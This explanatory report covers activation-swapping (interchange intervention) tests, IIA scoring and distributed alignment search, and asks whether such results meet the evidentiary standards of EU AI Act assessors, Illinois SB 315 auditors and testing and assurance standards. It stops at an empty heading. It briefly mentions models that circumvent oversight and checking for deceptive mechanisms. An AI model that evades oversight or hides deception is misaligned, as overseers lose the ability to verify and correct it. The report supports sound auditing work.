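# Evidentiary standards for causal activation-swapping tests in AI audits

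## How an activation-swapping test works and what it is meant to show

In an activation-swapping test, the experimenter runs a neural network on one input, copies part of its internal state into a run on a different input, and observes the resulting output. Researchers call this operation an interchange intervention, or a swap. A proposed mechanism for the network's behaviour implies a specific output for each swap, and the experimenter can count how often the network produces that output.

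Activation-swapping tests are appealing for auditing because tests from the outside cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and two networks can agree on all of those while arriving at their answers in different ways. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) presents explaining a language model's internal processes as an initial step towards auditing it for safety, trustworthiness and social bias. An auditor or conformity assessor (someone who establishes whether a product meets legal or standardised requirements) who received such an explanation would have to decide whether the swaps behind it are good evidence that the mechanism it describes is really in the model.

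### Activations, layers and sites

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called its activations. Its weights stay fixed after training, but its activations are recomputed for each input, so any information the network has computed about the current input must be in the activations.

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every position from the vector there and, through a component called attention, from the vectors at other positions. It then adds the update to the existing vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream, and later layers receive the results of earlier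 ones only through it. Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, so even a 50-token prompt has 1,600 combinations of layer and position.

A site is where a swap happens, specified by a layer, a token position and, where it matters, a component. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units researchers have used, from the full output vector of a layer, to the output of one block or attention head inside it, to a single neuron (one number in the vector). A unit can also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons.

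### One swap, step by step

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its version of the method with a network that receives three numbers, a, b and c, and returns their sum. Someone might claim that such a network first computes S = a + b, then adds c. This algorithm, with its named intermediate variable S, is the high-level causal model. It counts as causal because one can intervene on it by setting S to another value and working out what the answer would then be. The claim also names a site, L, where the network is supposed to hold S.

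The base input, whose run the experimenter will alter, is (1, 2, 3). The source input, which supplies the activation, is (4, 7, 4).

1. Run the source input through the network and store the activation at L.
2. Work out the algorithm's prediction. On the source input S is 4 + 7 = 11, and the base input still supplies c = 3, so the output should be 14.
3. Run the base input. Everything proceeds as usual up to L, where the stored activation overwrites the one that the network has just computed. The remaining layers then finish the run.
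4. Compare the output with 14.

The weights and the base input stay the same throughout. The correct sum is 6 for the base input and 15 for the source input, so an output of 14 is informative because it matches neither. If L carries something other than S, the output should be different. It would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if L carries only a, 1 + 7 + 3 = 11 if it carries only b, and 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 if it carries only c. If the network finishes the sum before L, the swap transplants the finished answer and the output is 15. If L carries nothing relevant, the output stays at 6.

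Now change the source input to (4, 5, 6), which is the pair that Geiger and colleagues used for their illustration.

| What the site carries | Output with source (4, 7, 4) | Output with source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| b only | 11 | 9 |
| c only | 7 | 9 |
| S = a + b | 14 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + c | 10 | 12 |
| the finished answer | 15 | 15 |

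With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the new source, the algorithm predicts an output of 12 if the site carries a + b, but a site carrying b + c or a + c would also give 12. Similarly, an output of 9 would not show which of the three numbers the site holds. A swap changes the output by the difference in the transplanted quantity between the two inputs. Every number rises by 3 from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6), so only the count of transplanted numbers matters. From (1, 2, 3) to (4, 7, 4), the rises are 3, 5 and 1, so each possible selection of numbers changes the output by a different amount.

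Geiger and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to agree for all pairs of base and source inputs. In a real model nobody can run all pairs, so the choice of pairs determines which rival explanations a test can exclude. It is easy to choose badly. If base and source always share the same *b*, a site that carries only the value of *a* will always pass as a site for *S*.

No choice of pairs can rule out the rival explanation that L holds a and b separately and later layers add them. In that case, the swap would transfer both numbers and the network would output 14, just as it would if L held the sum.

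### Counting agreement

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA: the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level causal model predicts. Write $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the network's output on base input b when site L takes its activation from source input s, and $A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the algorithm's output on b when its variable V takes the value it has on s. Over a set P of base–source pairs,

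$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (b,s) \text{ in } P \text{ with } N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)}{\text{number of pairs in } P}$$

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first hidden unit adds 0.45 of the first input to 0.05 of the second, and the second unit adds 0.05 of the first input to 0.5 of the second. The network outputs "true" if the two units sum to more than 1, which gives the right answer for all four input combinations. Under the claimed algorithm, the first unit carries the first input and the second unit carries the second. The four combinations form 16 ordered pairs, and testing both variables on each pair takes 32 swaps. Six fail, so IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

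In one failure, the base input is (false, true), the source input is (true, false), and the experimenter swaps the first unit. Under the algorithm, both inputs now count as true, so the answer should be "true". In the network, the units hold 0.45 and 0.5, and their sum of 0.95 is too low, so the answer is "false". On the ordinary input (true, true), the missing amount comes from small weights that connect each input to the other's unit. Behavioural testing cannot find this failure, because the network answers all four ordinary inputs correctly. One further training step, aimed at the swaps, raised IIA to 100% without changing those answers.

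*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states that an IIA of 1 for all variables indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. This interpretation requires testing every pair of inputs and every variable, so a score from a sample of pairs is only an estimate. If a task has only two answers, the result of a swap can match the algorithm's prediction by luck, or because the algorithm predicted no change and nothing changed. Geiger and colleagues therefore gave special weight in 2021 to what they call impactful pairs, those for which the algorithm predicts a different output after the swap. If base and source are the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy, so including such pairs can raise the score without testing the network's internal workings.

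Wu and colleagues rightly report reference points for Alpaca, which had to say "yes" only if an amount of money lay between two bounds. Alpaca got 85% of cases right, which roughly caps the IIA. For the floor, they swapped randomly chosen directions at the site and got an IIA of about 0.50 for two of their four candidate algorithms and about 0.60 for the other two. The two weaker candidates peaked at 0.72, only 0.12 above their floor of 0.60.

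### Swapping a whole state or part of one

The simplest swap replaces the entire activation vector at a site. This whole-state swap requires no training, and the experimenter chooses little beyond the site and the inputs. But if the site carries two variables, the swap transplants both, so the experimenter cannot test them separately.

A subspace swap replaces only chosen directions of the vector and leaves the rest at its base value. Swapping a chosen set of neurons may not work, because a network need not store one variable per neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of another AND network, whose two hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The first unit is 0.94 times the first input minus 0.34 times the second, and the second unit is 0.34 times the first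 input plus 0.94 times the second. The network answers "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8. With (false, true) as base and (true, true) as source, the algorithm predicts that swapping the first unit will give "true". But the units then hold 0.60 and 0.94, which total only 1.54, so the network answers "false". The swap fails because the first unit mixes both inputs. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees makes each one equal one of the inputs exactly, and swapping the first of these new coordinates gives a total of 1.88 and the answer "true", as predicted.

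In symbols, with $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the vectors at the site on the base and source runs and R for a rotation, the vector that goes into the altered run is

$$h' = R^{-1}\left(P_{\text{keep}}\,R\,h_b + P_{\text{swap}}\,R\,h_s\right)$$

where $P_{\text{swap}}$ retains the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, and $P_{\text{keep}}$ does the opposite. If the chosen coordinates are all of them, this is a whole-state swap again.

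In a real model, nobody knows the rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to find it by gradient descent, the same procedure of small corrective steps that trains neural networks. The experimenter fixes the site, the number of directions to swap and the algorithm under test, and freezes the network so that only the rotation can change. For each pair of base and source inputs, the experimenter computes the algorithm's output after the matching intervention and treats it as the correct label. The experimenter then runs the network with the subspace swap in place, using the current rotation, measures how far its output is from the label, and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce that distance. After repeating this with new pairs, the experimenter computes IIA with the final rotation. Because the search optimizes for agreement with the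 hypothesis under test, part of a high score may come from the fitting.

Wu and colleagues extended DAS to Boundless DAS, which also learns how many directions to swap. For Alpaca, the rotation alone has 16.8 million adjustable parameters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with one leftover subspace for activity unrelated to any of the variables.

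All these tests rely on an alignment map, a function that matches parts of the network's state to variables in the high-level causal model. For a whole-state swap, the map is just "the vector at L stands for S". With DAS, it includes a learned rotation and a choice of coordinates. If a report of a swap result omits the alignment map, readers can't tell what the experimenter tested.

### Measuring an effect and testing an algorithm

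Much of the published work with swaps measures how much a component matters, without testing an algorithm or predicting the output. This wider practice of copying activations between runs is called activation patching. Mueller and colleagues trace its popularity to a method that Vig and colleagues proposed in 2020 for assigning causal importance scores to neurons and attention heads. The method measures the indirect effect, which is the difference in some output measure between a normal run and a run in which the component takes another value. In the addition network, an output that moves from 6 to 14 is a change of 8, and one that moves from 6 to 9 is a change of 3. Both changes show that the component matters, and the larger one shows that it matters more for this pair.

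A causal-abstraction test checks whether the output matches the prediction of a stated algorithm. An output of 13 therefore fails the test, even though the effect is nearly as large as in a success.

The terminology blurs the distinction between the two kinds of study. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, which makes sense for the operation itself, since both involve the same copying. The paper notes that other researchers also use "patching" for replacing activations with zeros or averages, or even for arbitrary transformations. It also shows how the two kinds of study are related. Testing whether a group of neurons passes on the whole effect of a change of input amounts to testing a very simple algorithm, in which the input determines the state of these neurons and that state determines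 the output. Such an algorithm doesn't specify what the neurons represent. An auditor can therefore conclude very little from the phrase "we verified this by activation patching" until it is clear whether anyone wrote down a predicted output.

### How the method developed

The method goes back to Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They studied BERT, an early transformer language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. They compared BERT with an algorithm that has one intermediate variable, which records which of the two words is more general. They considered 36 possible sites for this variable in BERT, picked the most promising after random trials, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples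 in the dataset. BERT matched the algorithm on four groups of examples, the largest with 98 members, but not on the whole dataset. They calculated that if swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would be below 10⁻⁸. They conceded that the method was "not yet formally grounded".

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues grounded swaps in causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the algorithm and the matching interventions on the network have matching effects. Their procedure was to state the algorithm, search for an alignment between it and the network, and verify the alignment by swaps. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, on a harder set of sentence pairs, where BERT scored 88% and the LSTM 46%. For each site, they tested a million ordered pairs drawn from 1,000 examples. Parts of the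 algorithm held on substantial subsets of the examples in BERT and on much smaller subsets in the LSTM.

IIA and the idea of training a network to pass swap tests followed in 2022, and DAS and the Alpaca study followed in 2023. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version of *Causal Abstraction*, published in 2025, restates a range of techniques, including activation patching and DAS, in one formal language. This gives people who disagree about a result some common terms for discussing it.

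### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim a swap can support is that a site affects the output, and any reliable change in the output is enough to support it. In the addition network, every result in the table except 6 would count. The experimenter doesn't need to propose an algorithm, only to compare the result with the unaltered run.

A stronger claim is that the site carries a particular variable. To support it, the swap has to move the output to the predicted value, on pairs of inputs that separate this variable from other candidate variables. Researchers can look for variables with less effort by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a variable off the activations. But swaps are plainly better evidence for this claim, because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. When Geiger and colleagues tried both methods on BERT in 2021, probes could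 read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly all the sites they examined, while swaps indicated that the relation affected the output at only a few of them.

High scores can still mislead about what the variable is. In the 2023 experiments, Geiger and colleagues used DAS to look for the relation "this word entails that word" in BERT, and found directions in layer 9 with an IIA of 1.00. (Their scores are for the training pairs, from the best of three runs.) They then searched within those directions for a smaller set that carried only the identity of one of the words, and found one with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The apparent representation of entailment was what they called a "data structure" containing two word identities, like the addition network that holds a and b side by side. The same check on a network that had learned to compare pairs of objects gave about 0.50, no better than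 guessing, so the conclusion that this network represents sameness itself is better supported. The second search takes little extra work, and without it even a perfect score doesn't show whether the directions represent a computed relation or just the inputs to it.

The strongest claim is that the model computes the behaviour by the stated algorithm. For the addition network, this requires sites for both S and c. The network must also compute S from a and b before combining it with c, and all of this must hold across the inputs the claim covers. Even when these conditions are met, several algorithms may pass. Of the four that Wu and colleagues tried on Alpaca, two reached an IIA at or above the model's own accuracy. One checks the amount against the lower bound as a separate step and leaves the rest to the final step; the other checks each bound separately. The two are compatible because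 the first is a coarser description of the second, and Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca uses both checks. Their swaps are strong evidence against the other two candidates, one of which uses the midpoint between the bounds, but provide no evidence against algorithms that nobody proposed.

The claim also covers only a limited range of inputs. Wu and colleagues kept the two bounds between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made errors outside those limits and they needed a correct behaviour to explain. They also varied the inputs and the instructions, and report that the alignment held up. Their swaps do not show how Alpaca handles bounds less than 2.50 dollars apart, where it often goes wrong, and an auditor might well care more about those cases.

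## What auditors and conformity assessors require of a test method

When conformity assessors and auditors accept a test result as evidence, they rely on it for a conclusion they have to sign. A conformity assessor signs a certificate for a product, and an auditor signs a report on whether a company has done what it was required to do. Either may later have to explain to a regulator or a court why the result was good enough. The law determines what the assessor has to decide, and therefore which results are relevant. Testing and assurance standards mostly determine how reliable a method must be.

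The EU's AI Act and the audit law that Illinois passed in 2026 require documentation, test results and proof that the company followed its own procedures, but not evidence of the mechanism inside a model. Swap results can still go in the file, but whoever includes them has to justify the method.

### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used to recruit staff, identify people by their biometric features or assess asylum applications. The company that develops such a system, called the provider, must carry out a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording.

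Under Article 43, most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III need only internal control, a procedure in which the provider assesses itself with no outsider involved. The provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verifies that its development process and post-sale monitoring match the documentation. If the provider of a recruitment system ran activation swaps to show that the system ignores an applicant's sex, nobody outside the company would need to look at the result before the system went on sale.

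Outside assessors mainly assess biometric systems. Providers of these systems may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the European Commission can adopt instead. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied only part of one, the provider must use a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to assess conformity. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in that law, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements. A manufacturer does not need a third-party assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system as a safety component.

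The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter, so Articles 40 and 43 in Section 5, on standards and conformity assessment, keep the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, assessors have little to check until the requirements apply. The legislators acknowledge in a recital of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that late standards and late national frameworks for conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

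### What the technical documentation covers

Internal control and assessment by a notified body both rely on the technical documentation, whose minimum contents are listed in Annex IV. The contents closest to a description of mechanism are "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices, and an account of how the software components feed into one another. A provider can supply all of this by describing what it built and what it trained the system to do. The developers of Alpaca could have done so without knowing that the model checks an amount of money against each of its two bounds, because that procedure came from training and nobody specified it.

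The documentation must also describe the provider's validation and testing procedures, the data it used and the metrics by which it measured accuracy, robustness and compliance with other requirements. It must include test logs, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The provider must separately explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for this particular system. These items are clearly written with tests of outputs in mind, but the wording does not exclude a test that intervenes on activations.

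The Act's right to an explanation probably does not require evidence from a system's activations. Under Article 86, a person whom certain high-risk decisions seriously affect can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations, but it often has no access to the activations. It would be odd to read the article as demanding evidence that most deployers could not produce.

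### When an assessor may look inside the model

An assessor cannot swap activations through an interface that only accepts and returns text. The assessor needs either the model's parameters or a special interface that the provider builds, and the AI Act makes access to the parameters a last resort.

In Osborne Clarke's text of Annex VII, the notified body first examines the documentation, with full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary. It may then require the provider to supply more evidence or carry out more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can obtain the trained model and its relevant parameters only if it makes a reasoned request, needs them to assess conformity, and has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. Intellectual property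 and trade secret law still applies to this access.

A notified body could sometimes make this case, because a network can pass every behavioural test and still fail activation-swapping tests, as one of the small AND networks did. But the body would also have to explain why those failures matter for a legal requirement when every ordinary output is correct. This is easier to explain for a system with an enormous range of inputs, where a wrong mechanism is a reason to expect wrong outputs on untested inputs.

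Asking the provider to run the swaps as a further test is much simpler for the notified body, which then doesn't need the parameters. But the provider then controls nearly everything that can influence the score: the site, the input pairs and, with distributed alignment search (DAS), the fitting of the directions to swap. The notified body would therefore be wise to choose the final test pairs itself and withhold them from the provider until the alignment map is fixed.

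Certificates can last up to four years for the uses in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products, with extensions after reassessment, but a swap result applies to only one set of weights. Further training could move a variable to another site or replace the algorithm without changing the accuracy. Under Annex VII, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment. If a certificate relied on swap evidence, somebody would have to decide in advance which updates require repeating the swaps.

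### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The conformity assessment in Article 43 of the Act applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most chatbots. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts whom the Commission appoints. The Office can do this to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026.

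For these evaluations the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This list does not mention parameters, which Annex VII expressly includes for high-risk systems. "Further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover an interface for swaps, but a provider could dispute this, and Article 92 leaves the details to Commission implementing acts. Article 92 is a more promising basis for outside swap tests than Annex VII because the Commission does not have to exhaust every other means first when it investigates systemic risk.

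The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office order access to certain AI systems and explanations relating to them. This power covers AI in very large online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office may also appoint outside experts and auditors, as the text from the Future of Life Institute shows. An official could use the power to ask how a model reaches a certain kind of output, but the company would not have to answer with activation swaps, and the regulation contains no test for whether an explanation is true.

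### What Illinois requires of an auditor

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), enacted in July 2026, requires an annual independent audit of large frontier developers. These are companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement.

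The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, how it uses third parties in these assessments, and how it handles the risk that a model it uses internally will circumvent oversight. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the law as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that the processes "are actually operating as intended". These are the company's processes, so an auditor could find full compliance without learning anything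 about how the model computes its answers.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the audited company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The audit report must describe the methodology and the information the auditor reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it.

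The Act's definitions do not specify which auditing standards count as generally accepted for a frontier model. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that while the bill was in committee, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that even his next-door neighbour could have qualified as an auditor. Legislators then added rules about who may audit and what an audit should include, but a representative of the industry group TechNet still objected to private actors making "highly subjective determinations". The amendments answer Curran's complaint better than TechNet's. Rules on independence and expertise narrow the choice of auditor, but two competent auditors could still disagree about whether a swap score of 0.85 supports a developer's claim, and nothing in the Act would settle the disagreement.

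The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. This could include the model, but only if the auditor needs it to check compliance. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the review to take place on its premises. These restrictions are a reasonable way to protect valuable weights from theft, but they also make it hard for another laboratory to repeat the auditor's work.

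### How swap results could enter the file

A provider in the EU can include a swap test in its technical documentation as a testing procedure, with the logs and signed reports that Annex IV requires. The test would have to support a claim about one of the AI Act's requirements, such as robustness or the detection of bias. For example, swaps at a site that carries the applicant's sex could help to support the claim that the model's score does not depend on the applicant's sex, which might bear on one of these requirements. The claim that the model computes S before adding c does not correspond to any legal requirement.

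Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. For a swap protocol to have this effect, a European standards organisation would have to write it into a standard, and the Commission would have to publish the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Without such a standard, the provider has to describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead and persuade any notified body involved that they are adequate.

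In Illinois, activation-swapping tests are most likely to come under audit through the developer's own framework. If a company promises in its framework to check certain models by activation swaps before deployment, the auditor has to check whether it did. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how the developer implements its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publishes "we verified by activation patching that the model has no deceptive mechanism" might therefore have to show that its swaps reasonably supported that conclusion.

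*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes a much larger role for internal evidence, as the technical basis for private audits, certification, insurance and procurement. Under this proposal, developers would build models with "audit hooks" that keep unalterable logs of which internal pathways produced a decision, and certification bodies would run standardised intervention tests on each new version. The paper also claims that recording where a model's representations come from would satisfy documentation requirements under laws like the AI Act. This claim is too strong, because Annex IV of the Act lists many other items and doesn't mention internal representations.

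Sengupta and colleagues' own list of limitations is more useful to an assessor. One limitation is the lack of standardised benchmarks, which leaves audits with weak causal validation. Another is the danger of "explanation theater", their term for compelling accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny, which they warn could give auditors false confidence in the model's safety. Standardised tests would make results easier to compare but would not remove this danger by themselves, because every certification body could run the same swap protocol, get the same score and draw the same wrong conclusion.

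### What a testing laboratory must show

ISO/IEC 17025:2017 is the current international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. It applies to tests of everything from drinking water to steel and was not written with neural networks in mind, but it sets out what a laboratory must do before relying on a method it developed itself. Every swap protocol in use today is such a method.

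The laboratory has to validate the method, which means establishing by objective evidence that it is adequate for a specified intended use. Validation applies only to that use, so validating a swap test on small networks that add numbers does not validate it for a language model with billions of parameters. A laboratory that changes a validated method must determine how the change affects the method's validity, and validate it again if the original validation no longer holds. Replacing whole-state swaps with fitted subspace swaps would surely be such a change.

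The standard suggests several ways to validate a method. A laboratory can test reference materials with known properties, vary the conditions to check how robust the result is, compare the method with another validated one, or have other laboratories test the same items. For swap tests, the equivalent of a reference material is a network whose mechanism the experimenter knows, usually because somebody built it in. The laboratory then records the method's performance characteristics, such as measurement range, accuracy, selectivity, repeatability and reproducibility.

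Selectivity is a test's ability to respond to the thing of interest and not to something similar. A chemist would not expect to make an unselective test selective by repeating it. In the addition network, swaps from the source (4, 7, 4) were selective, but swaps from (4, 5, 6) were not.

A testing laboratory must also evaluate its measurement uncertainty, meaning how far the true value could plausibly lie from the reported one. If the method does not allow a rigorous calculation, the laboratory must estimate the uncertainty from theory or experience. When it declares that an item passes or fails, it needs a documented decision rule that takes the uncertainty into account. Suppose the threshold for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 0.90, and a laboratory measures 0.91 with an uncertainty of 0.03. The item passes under a lenient rule, because the measured value is above the threshold,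 but fails under a strict one, because the true value could be 0.88. Either rule can be defensible, but the laboratory has to choose one before it knows which favours the client.

### How sure an auditor has to be

Auditors who examine something other than historical financial statements often work under ISAE 3000, a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board that distinguishes two levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that a company's statement is correct in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

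The difference between limited and reasonable assurance matters for swaps because failures are easier to interpret than successes. An auditor who runs a modest number of well-chosen swaps and finds no contradiction might be able to give limited assurance about a narrow claim. To give reasonable assurance that the model uses the stated algorithm, the auditor would also have to address rival algorithms that predict the same outputs and the possibility that the fitting produced the agreement.

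At either level, the auditor needs evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, meaning relevant and reliable. More evidence does not make up for poor quality, so even a million swaps on badly chosen pairs would not be appropriate evidence.

ISAE 3000 also requires suitable criteria, the benchmarks against which the auditor judges a statement. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria allow different auditors to reach reasonably consistent conclusions. "The explanation is faithful to the model" is not suitable as it stands. "For these two variables at these sites, IIA is at least 0.95 on pairs drawn by this procedure, and no listed rival algorithm reaches 0.70" would be much closer, although somebody would still need to justify the numbers. An auditor may rely on an interpretability expert to run the swaps, but must evaluate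 the expert's competence and objectivity and whether the work is adequate, and remains responsible for the conclusion.

A more modest option is an agreed-upon procedures engagement, which gives no assurance and falls under another standard of the same board. The auditor carries out steps that the client has agreed to and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. For example, an auditor could rerun a developer's swaps on the same pairs, confirm that IIA was 0.93, and report only that result. With current methods, this is probably the easiest kind of swap report for an auditor to sign, but readers may take the signature as support for the developer's interpretation.

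### The known error rate

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court gave federal judges a flexible list of factors to consider before admitting scientific expert testimony: whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its operation, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Swap tests do well on testability and publication, but the error rate factor is harder to satisfy.

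A test method's error rate is how often the whole procedure leads to the wrong verdict, either by accepting a mechanism that is not in the model or by rejecting one that is. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does not measure this. An IIA of 0.95 means that 5% of the swaps disagreed with the proposed algorithm. To measure the error rate, researchers have to apply the procedure to many models whose mechanisms they know and count the mistakes.

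Suppose that a procedure passes a share s of true claims about mechanisms and a share f of false ones, and that a share p of all the claims that reach it are true. The probability that a claim is true, given that it passes, is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

As an illustration, if a test passes 95% of true claims (s = 0.95) and 20% of false ones (f = 0.20), and half of all claims tested are true, a claim that passes is about 83% likely to be true. If only one claim in ten is true, the figure falls to about 35%. The second case is a concern because a researcher can try many sites and algorithms and submit only the combination that scored best. An assessor therefore needs to know how the claim was selected as well as the test's error rate.

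### Four questions for a validated method

An assessor should first find out what the test measures. The validation report must state a claim that a result could contradict, and say whether the claim concerns a site, a variable or a whole algorithm. It should also give the alignment map, the predicted output for each swap, and the rival explanations that the chosen input pairs can rule out.

The range of a swap test includes at least the set of inputs tested and the kinds of model and variable for which somebody has validated the procedure. A claim about Alpaca should cover only the price ranges that Wu and colleagues tested. An assessor who moves to a larger model, or from sums to something as hard to define as an intention to deceive, is working outside the test's range until a new validation covers the change.

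The error rate should come from cases with known answers that resemble the case at hand. It has to cover the entire procedure, including searching for a site and fitting any directions, since errors can enter at each step. False acceptances and false rejections need separate figures because their consequences differ. If the test is supposed to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, the assessor will care most about how often the test misses one that is present.

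Finally, another laboratory should be able to get the same result. Repeating whole-state swaps with the same weights, pairs and software should give almost identical outputs, which is a useful but weak check for mistakes. DAS can find different directions when it is restarted, so the laboratory should report every run, not just the best. A much harder test is to give a second laboratory only the model and the claim, and have it choose its own pairs and find its own alignment map. If it finds a different site or algorithm, the two laboratories may have found compatible descriptions of the same mechanism, as happened with Alpaca, or at least one of them is wrong. The validated method needs a rule for telling these cases apart.

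## What agreement under swaps proves in theory

A swap test compares a network with an algorithm. What a perfect score proves depends on how freely the experimenter may match parts of the network to parts of the algorithm. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, does not specify how much freedom to allow. In 2025, researchers in Zürich and Lausanne proved that if the matching is unrestricted, practically any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task.

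### The formal definition

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The network's variables are its activations, and the addition algorithm's variables are a, b, c, S and the output. Running a model means applying the rules until every variable has a value. An intervention replaces one or more rules, usually with a fixed value.

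Two functions connect the models. The state map, τ, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. The intervention map, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Write $N_i$ for the network under intervention i and $A_{\omega(i)}$ for the algorithm under the matching intervention. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

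$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, intervening and translating must commute: it makes no difference which comes first. In the addition network with (1, 2, 3) as base and (4, 7, 4) as source, one can overwrite the activation at L, let the network finish and read off 14. Or one can translate first, set S to 11 in the algorithm, add 3 and also get 14.

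The equation covers the whole state, so τ must also give S = 11 at the site. Distributed alignment search (DAS) doesn't check this. It trains the map on outputs alone, and good agreement on outputs counts as sufficient evidence for the rest of the state.

Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. It requires a measure of similarity between the two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the similarities in one number. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the case where a match scores 1, a mismatch scores 0, and the statistic is the average. Other researchers have proposed using the largest discrepancy instead. A network that follows the algorithm on 99% of swaps and fails badly on the rest has an IIA of 0.99 but a large maximum discrepancy. An auditor looking for rare,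 serious failures might well prefer to measure the maximum discrepancy.

### Constructive, distributed and input-restricted abstraction

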